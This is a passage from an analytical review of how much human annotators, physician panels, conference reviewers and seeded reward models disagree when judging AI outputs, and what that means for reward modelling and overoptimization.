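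The coding supports a weaker conclusion, that most disputed pairs have some feature sensible people could disagree about. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, which shows no sign of whether an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. None of the ten categories covers such slips. The "errors" category is for mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another may miss. The researchers also did not compare the disputed pairs with pairs on which everyone agreed. Many of those pairs presumably contain one long and one short response too, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how often length caused a dispute.

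The samples are also so small that a share of 20% could easily be off by eight to eleven points. The coders agreed moderately well on the causes of disagreement, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 on a demanding test that counted only identical sets of causes as agreement.

When a prompt is underspecified, annotators can disagree even if neither is wrong and they have the same tastes. An annotator who thinks the user wanted a working imitation of a database server would probably change their verdict on learning that the user wanted a description. The disagreement is real, but one more sentence in the prompt could remove it.

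### How reward models score disputed pairs

If a reward model gave both responses in a disputed pair nearly equal scores, optimization would push only weakly toward either one. In principle, a Bradley-Terry model can do this for evenly split pairs, provided the training data includes every vote and the model can identify such pairs from their text.

Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset, using either majority labels or every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs. They report that the models scored contested pairs about as decisively as agreed ones. However, one regression model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 labels, was less decisive on contested pairs. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie.

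Another of their tests is stronger evidence. They checked whether a small gap could identify a contested pair, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the models with a single score per response got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label made the Bradley-Terry model less confident in general but didn't help it identify contested pairs. Its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.44, compared with 0.46 for majority labels.

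They then trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and marks a pair as contested if the means are close relative to the standard deviations. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models. Another version, which predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

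These results show that disagreement is partly predictable from the text, so it can't come only from random slips made at the same rate on every pair. But people may also make more mistakes when responses are close in quality or hard to check, and a model could learn to recognize those pairs. A large σ could mean that people have different tastes or that each person gives inconsistent judgments.

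On MultiPref, the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner about as often in contested pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%), though on HelpSteer2 it did so less often in contested pairs (57.3% against 64.6%). When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. On underspecified prompts, it gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked the user to clarify 6.94. Optimizing against this judge would therefore push a policy towards compliance and away from asking questions, which some annotators would call an improvement and others would not.

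### Asking the same person again

Political scientists ran into a similar problem in the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same survey questions at different times were barely correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators do both, and that developers should check whether a judgment reflects a real preference before combining it with others.

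Their first dataset is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. They found 136 cases where the same person had rated responses to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. Most of these cases were not exact repeats. The prompt was identical in 135 cases, but the response was also identical in only 65. In the other 70, the scores could differ because the responses did. The model was also the same in 44 of the 65, which left 44 exact repeats.

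Some of the 44 are hard to explain as preferences. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a chatbot response that only repeated the user's question at 47 one time and 1 the other. Others of the 44 are easier to explain. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.

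Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the rating process and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings. They take this as evidence for their categories, but under their coding rules the coder had to ask whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which nearly guaranteed the result.

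The bigger limitation is that these cases were selected for being inconsistent. The derivation above needs the share of all exact repeats on which people agreed with themselves, but the paper doesn't report how many repeats had scores less than 15 points apart. Forty-four inconsistent repeats would be alarming out of 60, but much less so out of 1,000.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, does have a denominator, but no exact repeats. 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of them to be equivalent in meaning. Annotators rated the equivalent prompts within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which looks like a reaction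 to wording or a lapse of attention. But another "equivalent" pair consists of a question about which degrees are common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and a question about where its current chief executive went to college. A person could reasonably see the second question as a little more intrusive because it is about a named individual. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the researchers acknowledge that these judgments need independent checking.

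### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. If so, the choice of annotators matters a great deal even when they all appear equally qualified.

For this analysis, they measured each annotator's consistency within themes, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than on repeated or similar prompts. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance of a random sample of all that annotator's ratings. A low ratio means that the annotator gave prompts on the same theme similar scores. But prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are, so an annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones can count as inconsistent.

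The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels towards permissiveness. But the ratio may partly measure strictness. A strict annotator who rates nearly every self-harm prompt close to 100 will have lower variance within that theme than a more lenient one who distinguishes between the prompts.

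It is also unclear how many labels filtering flipped. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% may be the sum of the two, in which case filtering out the inconsistent annotators accounts for only about 11%. Some close calls would presumably flip even if the researchers dropped half the annotators at random.

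A more informative result of theirs is that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, which varied more between themes than between annotators. If the ratio does measure instability, instability depends more on the question than on the annotator, and screening out unreliable annotators would remove little of it.

### A consistency test that compared different people

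Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built SAGE, a test of whether a judge gives the same verdict when two answers are swapped. They also ran it on 20 graduate students, using 50 questions with six answers each. The students' verdicts were inconsistent 14.5% of the time when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and 33.2% of the time when all six came from one capable model.

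Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students so that nobody could remember their earlier answers. The human figures are therefore rates of disagreement between people, equivalent to agreement of about 86% and 67%. They don't show whether any one student would have given the same verdict twice, which is the information missing elsewhere. The figures for AI judges do come from the same model answering twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, contradicted itself on 7.2% of the easier pairs and 25.0% of the harder ones.

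The paper also reports that human judgments often failed to form a logical ranking. For each question, it counts how many of the 30 verdicts (15 pairs in two orders) would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six answers. The averages were 2.2 for the easier set and 6.5 for the harder one. Most of these changes reflect the same disagreement counted again, because every pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change. In the harder set, 33.2% of the 15 pairs had conflicting verdicts, which accounts for at least 5.0 of the 6.5 changes. In the easier set, conflicting pairs account for nearly all the changes. The remaining changes don't show that any student was illogical, because pooling the verdicts of several people with consistent rankings can also produce a cycle.

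People agreed less on the harder pairs and took longer to compare them (10.4 minutes per pair instead of 7.3). We would expect this whether disagreement comes from error or from real difference. When answers are close in quality, mistakes are more likely, and small differences in taste are more likely to decide the result.

### Letting people accept several responses

People may also disagree because they had to choose between responses they found equally acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items that a rater could reasonably rate in more than one way.

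One way to detect this is to let people accept as many responses as they like. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and give a short written reason. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions and often involved religion, language or ethnicity. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts in the final data.

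On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted two or more responses, and on 23 prompts all three did. Chua and colleagues use the term "hidden consensus" for the accepted responses that a single-winner system would discard.

The 79% mostly follows from how often people accepted responses, so it is weak evidence that they agreed about which ones were acceptable. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the chance that at least two of three people would accept a given response would be 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³, or about 72%. Repeating the calculation gives a chance of about 80% that at least two of a prompt's three responses would each be accepted by at least two people, almost exactly what the study found. Random acceptance would also produce at least two unanimously accepted responses on about 18% of prompts, compared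 with the 21.5% observed.

People gave reasons for their choices, and the ones Chua and colleagues quote are sensible, which suggests they weren't accepting responses at random. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three people accepted practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business communication. But the headline figure doesn't show whether people accepted responses after considering them or were just generally willing to say yes.

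The more useful finding is that individuals accepted more than one response to the same prompt in 225 of 321 cases (70%). A forced choice would have recorded one winner each time and counted the other acceptable responses as losers. But people can accept two responses and still clearly prefer one. Participants weren't asked which response they liked best, so this study can't show how many forced choices would have been arbitrary.

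The study also shows how much the method of picking winners can matter. Chua and colleagues report that response A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall (220, compared with 212 for A and 193 for C). But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so the winner on those prompts depended on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. If that rule was to take the first response in the list, it would explain much of A's lead.

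### The case for one right answer

Many statistical methods for combining judgments assume that each item has one true label. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the classic version, developed to estimate doctors' error rates without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority verdict. It estimates how often each annotator agrees with that guess, uses those estimated accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

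In a simple version for two-way choices, each annotator has one accuracy a, and a vote for a response adds a weight of log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds that it is the better one. An annotator who is right 84% of the time has a weight of 1.66, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so it takes five of the less accurate annotators to outvote the more accurate one. This weighting is better than counting votes equally if each comparison has one true label and annotators make their mistakes independently.

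If the assumption fails, the method can go badly wrong, because it cannot distinguish a person with unusual taste from a person who is reliably wrong. Suppose 84% of annotators always prefer the longer response and 16% always prefer the shorter one. The method would always choose the longer response as the true answer and estimate the minority's accuracy at close to zero. It would then give the minority negative weights, so their votes for the shorter response would count as evidence for the longer one.

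Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is error or real difference. At one end of their spectrum are tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where any disagreement is a mistake. In the middle are tasks with clear guidelines but some ambiguous items, such as labeling images. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, which require people to draw on their own experiences and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreement on the first kind of task and preserve it on the last, though they expect some careless errors on every kind.

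A single dataset of chatbot comparisons can contain all of these types. Several of the disputes above look like mistakes about a right answer. A chatbot that repeats the user's question has failed, and a rating of 91 for one such response in PRISM is hard to defend. The mathematics answer that uses the wrong algorithm is wrong whether or not an annotator notices. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disputes Zhang and colleagues coded in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. For these disputes, it makes sense to look for more careful or more knowledgeable annotators.

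### The case for several

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the assumption that every item has one correct label. They argue that disagreement often carries information about the item, such as its ambiguity, and that researchers lose this information when they force annotators to agree.

To illustrate the danger, Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wanted to classify television programs by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their coders to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime show full of fights. The coders were applying the same rules, but few viewers would have classified the shows that way.

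Two annotators can give different answers and both be right, as with a question in Chua and colleagues about when Malaysia became independent. One person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Dawid and Skene's method would pick one date and lower the estimated accuracy of everyone who chose the other. The underspecified prompts in *Diverging Preferences* are similar, and so are many disputes over whether to comply or refuse, where annotators can understand both responses and still disagree about what a chatbot should do.

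Verbosity, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, is harder to classify as error or real difference. Some people may consistently prefer short answers, in which case there are several standards and more labeling won't merge them. Or the same people may prefer a short answer one day and a long one the next. MultiPref could help distinguish these cases even without exact repeats, because its 189 annotators judged about 225 pairs each. If annotators who favored shorter responses in one half of their pairs also tended to favor them in the other half, the difference would be stable. If they didn't, much of the disagreement about length would come from inconsistency within each person, and averaging over more judgments would remove it.

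## Expert panels judging the same outputs

Several recent benchmarks ask experts to judge medical or legal answers that annotators disagree about, and some combine a panel's verdicts in the hope that individual quirks will cancel out. But two experts often disagree about as much as two ordinary annotators do. Whether two panels disagree less depends largely on where their members come from.

### How much averaging helps

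Suppose an expert's score for a response is T + e, where T is the average score that the expert's whole pool would give and e is the expert's own deviation from it. The reliability of a single expert, ρ, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from T. It is also the correlation we would expect between two experts from that pool. If k experts average their scores and their deviations are independent, T stays the same and the variance of the deviations shrinks by a factor of k. The expected correlation between two such panels is then

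kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of a panel's average rating from the reliability of a single member. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an earlier study that found a reliability of 0.43 between clinicians. If that is the reliability of a single clinician, a panel of two has a reliability of 0.60, and a panel of five has 5 × 0.43/(1 + 4 × 0.43) = 0.79. Two panels of five could therefore agree fairly well even though any two of their members agree poorly.

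The deviations can be lasting preferences as well as mistakes. A physician's lasting preference for cautious answers averages out just as a lapse of attention does, as long as both panels come from one pool and each new member is as likely to prefer bold answers as cautious ones.

Averaging doesn't remove systematic differences between panels drawn from different pools. Suppose the average scores of two pools correlate at 0.8, perhaps because one pool trained under different guidelines. With the same single-expert reliability of 0.43, the expected correlation between panels is 0.8 times the Spearman-Brown value. That gives 0.34 for single experts, 0.63 for panels of five and 0.78 for panels of fifty, and it can't exceed 0.8 however large the panels are.

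Only some systematic differences between pools can change how systems rank. If one pool is stricter by the same amount on every response, it scores all systems lower but ranks them in the same order. The ranking can change if one pool cares more about thoroughness and the other about brevity.

### Individual experts

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected realistic tasks, such as preparing slide decks and spreadsheets, from 44 occupations. Experts in the relevant occupation then compared unlabeled pieces of finished work, taking over an hour per comparison on average. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors who compared chatbot responses for Ouyang and colleagues.

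OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as only 5% below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The gap is proportionally larger when measured from chance, which would be about 50% if ties were rare. The experts would then be about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16.

In HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, physicians have a narrower task. They decide whether a chatbot's response to a health conversation meets a written criterion. The HealthBench paper reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and an AI grader. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time.

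Most cases had two graders, so the split rate is roughly the rate at which two physicians disagreed. Two graders who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. With a split rate of 22.5%, kappa is about 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. The true value is probably a little higher, because a few cases had up to five graders, which made a split more likely. The split rate also implies raw agreement of about 77%, which is above the range HealthBench reports, so the paper probably used a different measure.

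Borgohain and Mariathas then found that the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the identity of the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. The 2.4% figure means that few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. But physicians with identical pass rates can still disagree about which responses should pass.

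The unexplained 81.8% of the variance includes more than disagreement between physicians. The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained part also includes differences between responses that both physicians noticed, such as whether a response told the user to call an ambulance. The two can be roughly separated using the kappa calculated above. About 36% of the variance is common to two physicians judging the same case. The criterion accounts for 16 points of that, which leaves about 21 points for differences between responses on which they agreed. The other 61 points or so of the unexplained variance are disagreement between physicians that general strictness doesn't account for.

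Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. Neither medical specialty nor an AI model's numerical representation of the text's meaning helped. Physicians judging cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as others, but this was a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged.

A separate group of physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. At that ratio, a 15% chance of disagreement would become 31%. When the medical question itself was unsettled but nothing was missing, the odds were 1.01 times as high, or almost unchanged.

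One plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed and that a good answer should include that uncertainty. But if the user never mentions their age or current medication, each physician has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones. Underspecified prompts caused disputes in *Diverging Preferences* in much the same way. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conversations with missing context may also differ from the others in other ways. Supplying the context would probably help, but most of the disagreement would remain.

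Agreement was higher in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), in which ten physicians marked short answers from five language models as correct or incorrect. The questions came from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state examination, and the physicians could see the reference answer. On the 200 questions that all ten judged, pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.612. They agreed much less about how hard the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208.

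When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, agreement rose to 88.3% and kappa to 0.709. We would expect this increase if much of the disagreement came from individual deviations, because a majority vote removes some of them on one side of the comparison. If we treat the kappa of 0.612 as a single-rater reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.89 between two panels of five physicians from this pool.

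However, only two physicians judged each of the other 3,600 questions, which made up most of the benchmark. A tenth physician stepped in when the two did not reach a majority on at least one answer. That physician's vote settled 2,537 of 18,000 answers, or 14%. On those answers the "physician consensus" depended on one person's judgment, and another physician in the same role would presumably have settled some of them differently.

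### Two groups of physicians

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two independently organized physician groups on a much larger scale in *ClinConsensus*. Their benchmark, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each medical case. Both groups judged responses from 11 models to the same 250 cases, which gives 82,500 matched decisions.

Agreement between the two groups was reported as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of decisions on which both groups gave it, divided by the total number of times the two groups gave it. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, with a mean of 0.772. Because the two groups marked close to half of the criteria as met (51.0% and 54.3%), macro-F1 is close to the share of decisions on which they agreed. The mean corresponds to agreement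 of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54.

The two groups may not have deserved equal trust. The first had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still in specialist training. The second had 45, nearly all of them attending physicians, who have finished it. The second group's seniority is a reason to trust it more, but there was no answer key to confirm that its judgments were more accurate.

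This also may not be disagreement between panels. For each model, 8 to 17 physicians in the first group and 4 to 31 in the second worked through the 250 cases, with a few others checking their work. The physicians seem to have divided the work, with one physician making each decision. If so, neither group averaged its members' judgments, and the kappa of 0.54 reflects both individual deviations and any systematic difference between residents and attending physicians. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't predict better agreement just because 90 people shared the work.

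Zheng and colleagues suggest that the groups disagreed more about some models because those models' responses left important details implicit. In one case, a patient had diabetes, high blood pressure and chest tightness. Claude Opus 4.6's response covered the likely problems and warning signs, but gave only general advice on several points where the criteria asked for specifics, such as when to seek emergency care. The groups disagreed about whether general advice was enough, and macro-F1 was 0.253, compared with 0.921 for Grok 4.1 Fast's response to the same case.

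The example is convincing, but the differences in agreement between models could partly reflect who judged them or how the second group organized its work. At least 21 physicians in that group judged each of the four models with the highest agreement, while between 4 and 12 judged each of the other seven.

### Panels that judged hospital cases again

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used panels in the stricter sense. For each of 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg, two senior specialists reviewed the records separately, then met and agreed on a diagnosis. They also scored one AI model's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and patient safety.

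A second panel rescored 30 of these AI diagnoses. Its agreement with the first panels, measured by kappa, was 0.41 for the main diagnosis, 0.32 for safety, 0.31 for reasoning and 0.15 for alternative diagnoses. This is low for specialists, especially since the second panel was given the first panels' diagnoses as the correct answers. But the second panel did not see the patients' records, so it couldn't judge whether an unexpected suggestion by the model made sense. With only 30 cases, the estimates are also very imprecise. The rank correlation for the main diagnosis was 0.40, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66.

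The most senior specialists then formed two tie-breaker panels and diagnosed 20 cases again. Measured against their diagnoses, the original panels scored 2.57 out of 5, and nine of the ten AI models scored higher. (A table caption in the paper gives the number as seven, but the table lists higher scores for nine.) Bassett and colleagues conclude that the original panels may have been at fault for some of the models' apparent failures.

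That may well be true of these 20 cases, but we can't infer much from them about expert panels in general. The researchers chose the cases on which the models and the original panel disagreed most, and a panel is especially likely to be wrong when it disagrees with nearly every other evaluator. A new panel would probably have sided with the original one less often on these cases than on a random sample, even if it was no more accurate than the original. The senior specialists also saw the models' diagnoses before giving their own, and agreement among several models could persuade a panel whether or not the models are right.

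### Two committees for the same papers

In a cleaner test in 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, program chairs of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, randomly split its reviewers into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Both committees followed the same instructions, and because the split was random, neither had better credentials.

Both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, for a kappa of 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and a different committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

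This is less agreement than the Spearman-Brown formula would suggest. Cortes and Lawrence, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.5. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average of three reviews. If the scores were normally distributed and each committee had accepted the top quarter by average score, each would have accepted a little over 60% of the papers the other accepted. The actual figure was closer to 50%. Chance could explain much of that gap in the small 2014 sample, but not in the larger 2021 sample. One possible reason for the gap is that reviewers also discuss the papers and a senior member makes a recommendation, which gives the committees more chances to differ than if they simply averaged scores.

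Even if the prediction held and the correlation between panels were 0.75, more than a third of the papers at the top would change. Best-of-n sampling also keeps only the top of a distribution, so two panels whose scores correlate well overall could often choose different responses as the best of a large sample.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked at what happened to the papers over the following seven years. Review scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If expert panels judge AI outputs in a similar way, they will agree that early training improved a weak model but disagree more about later changes to a good one, which are the changes that matter for locating where overoptimization begins.

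### Scores and rankings

Replacing a panel may change every system's score without changing which system is best. The tie-breaker panels in the hospital study provide some evidence, because Bassett and colleagues report the models' scores against both sets of panels. For both columns below, a jury of three AI models scored each system's diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the panel's.

| System | Score against original panels, up to 300 cases | Rank | Score against senior panels, 20 cases | Rank |
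|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 1 | 3.29 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.24 | 2 | 2.95 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.22 | 3 | 3.22 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.19 | 4= | 3.03 | 4 |
| o3 | 3.19 | 4= | 3.09 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.17 | 6 | 2.96 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.93 | 7 | 2.48 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.92 | 8 | 2.97 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 2.88 | 9 | 2.79 | 8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.87 | 10 | 2.60 | 9 |

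GPT-5.1 stayed first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second to seventh and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to fifth. The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.7. The cases changed along with the panel, so not all of this movement comes from the change of panel. With only 20 cases, most of the models in the middle are also too close together to rank confidently. Isolating the effect of the panel would require comparing the two rankings on the same cases.

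The change in the models' scores on those 20 cases is easier to attribute to the panel. The researchers selected the cases because most models had scored badly on them against the original panels. Against the senior panels, the models scored only slightly lower on these cases, on average, than on the full set.

The larger physician comparison doesn't settle the question either. Zheng and colleagues report that their two groups marked similar shares of criteria as met, but they don't rank the 11 models separately by each group's verdicts. They do compare rankings from two automated judges, GPT-5.1 and a smaller model trained on physicians' decisions. GPT-5.1 was stricter with every model, and the share of criteria it marked as met was lower by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The rankings also differed, which a difference in strictness alone would not have caused. GPT-5.2 came first under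 both judges, but only two of the top three models were the same, and the rank correlation was 0.79.

In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and did especially well on aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A panel that gave less weight to presentation might have ranked GPT-5 first.

The evidence suggests that a clear leader tends to stay first when the evaluators change, but closely matched systems often swap ranks. This matters for overoptimization because evaluators have to rank successive versions of the same policy to find the peak. These versions are probably closer in quality than models from different companies, so a new panel could easily reorder them.

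### Broad judgments and narrow checks

Experts can agree almost perfectly if the question is narrow enough. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that involve drawings, maps, charts and medical images. Like the tasks in *GDPval*, most of them end in a finished document, but experts judge it against an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently graded the same deliverable. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts, and all three agreed on 99.7% of criteria.

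Singh and colleagues expected this, because the criteria are "objective, factual checks", such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance. The study also left out the criteria with the lowest weights. Even so, the raters could reach 99.8% only by making almost no careless mistakes. Nearly every criterion in the benchmark has a written justification that cites the source of the correct value, and if the raters could see these, that would help explain the figure.

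Dividing a judgment into yes-or-no questions does not by itself produce this result. Physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of the criteria in HealthBench and *ClinConsensus*, which are also yes-or-no questions. Many of those questions are about whether a response is sufficiently clear, complete or cautious, so each physician has to decide how much is enough. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement on HealthBench criteria with more of this evaluative language, although this language explained only about 1% of the variation from case to case. The criteria in *MKA* state the expected value, which leaves much less to decide.

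Somebody still has to make the broad judgment, but earlier, when writing the rubric. One expert wrote the criteria for each task in *MKA* and gave each a weight from 1 to 5, and a second expert in the same occupation reviewed the task. Another expert of equal standing might have included different criteria or weighted them differently, and so preferred a different deliverable. Agreement of 99.8% means that it hardly matters who applies the rubric. To find out whether it matters who writes it, researchers would have to ask several experts to write rubrics for the same task independently.

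Some evidence suggests that experts find it hard to put their standards into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They edited the model using a description of each expert's background, and then also included the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The editing method may partly explain this result, and the experts described their criteria only after scoring the proposals. But if experts' stated criteria often differ from how they judge, a rubric built from those criteria will leave out part of what they care about.

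Lin and colleagues also found it easier to reproduce scores for qualities that experts could judge from the proposal itself than for those that depended on outside knowledge or values. Narrow checks are likely to work best for the first kind, so a rubric with only narrow checks may favor what is easy to verify. A policy optimized against such a rubric could satisfy more and more of the criteria while experts who compare whole documents come to prefer the policy's earlier work. The graders applying the rubric would agree almost perfectly throughout, so measuring their agreement would not reveal the problem.

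## Replacing one gold reward model with another

It is hard to replace an expert panel without also changing other things, such as the members' training or the records they see. Researchers can, however, train several equally trusted reward models that differ only in their random seed. They can then have the models score the same outputs, before and after optimization, and check whether the scores rise and fall together.

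### Twenty-five reward models from the same data

In the original experiment, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google pretrained five copies of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text each copy saw. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task's preference data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. One task used the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, and another used Anthropic's comparisons of helpful chat responses.

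The 25 models of one size had nearly the same held-out accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points on these two tasks. But when two models each picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, they often picked different ones.

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy | Same pick, shared pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining | Share of gain, shared pretraining | Share of gain, different pretraining |
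|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 65.8% | 70% | 45% | 95% | 81% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% | 65% | 39% | 93% | 75% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% | 57% | 40% | 89% | 76% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% | 62% | 41% | 93% | 79% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% | 58% | 41% | 90% | 80% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% | 55% | 44% | 89% | 81% |

Models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses more than half the time at every size. They still agreed much more often than random picks would, which is 6% of the time, but a developer would not have expected so much disagreement from their held-out accuracies.

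A different pick may still be nearly as good by the other model's standard. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's average scores, measure this. For the largest summary models, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 16 scored 2.45 with the model that picked it and 2.02 with models from other pretraining seeds. The other models' scores therefore rose by 76% as much as the picking model's own. (Comparing averages in this way requires a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry model does not supply. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty in training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.)

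Both results are about what we would expect if the models' scores for responses to the same prompt were normally distributed with a correlation of roughly 0.77. With two responses to choose from, two such models pick the same one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation. Setting ρ to 0.77 gives 78%, which is the rate Eisenstein and colleagues found for the largest summary models. The second model's expected gain is then ρ times the first model's, or 77%, very close to the 76% in the table. Even this respectable correlation led to a different choice on most prompts.

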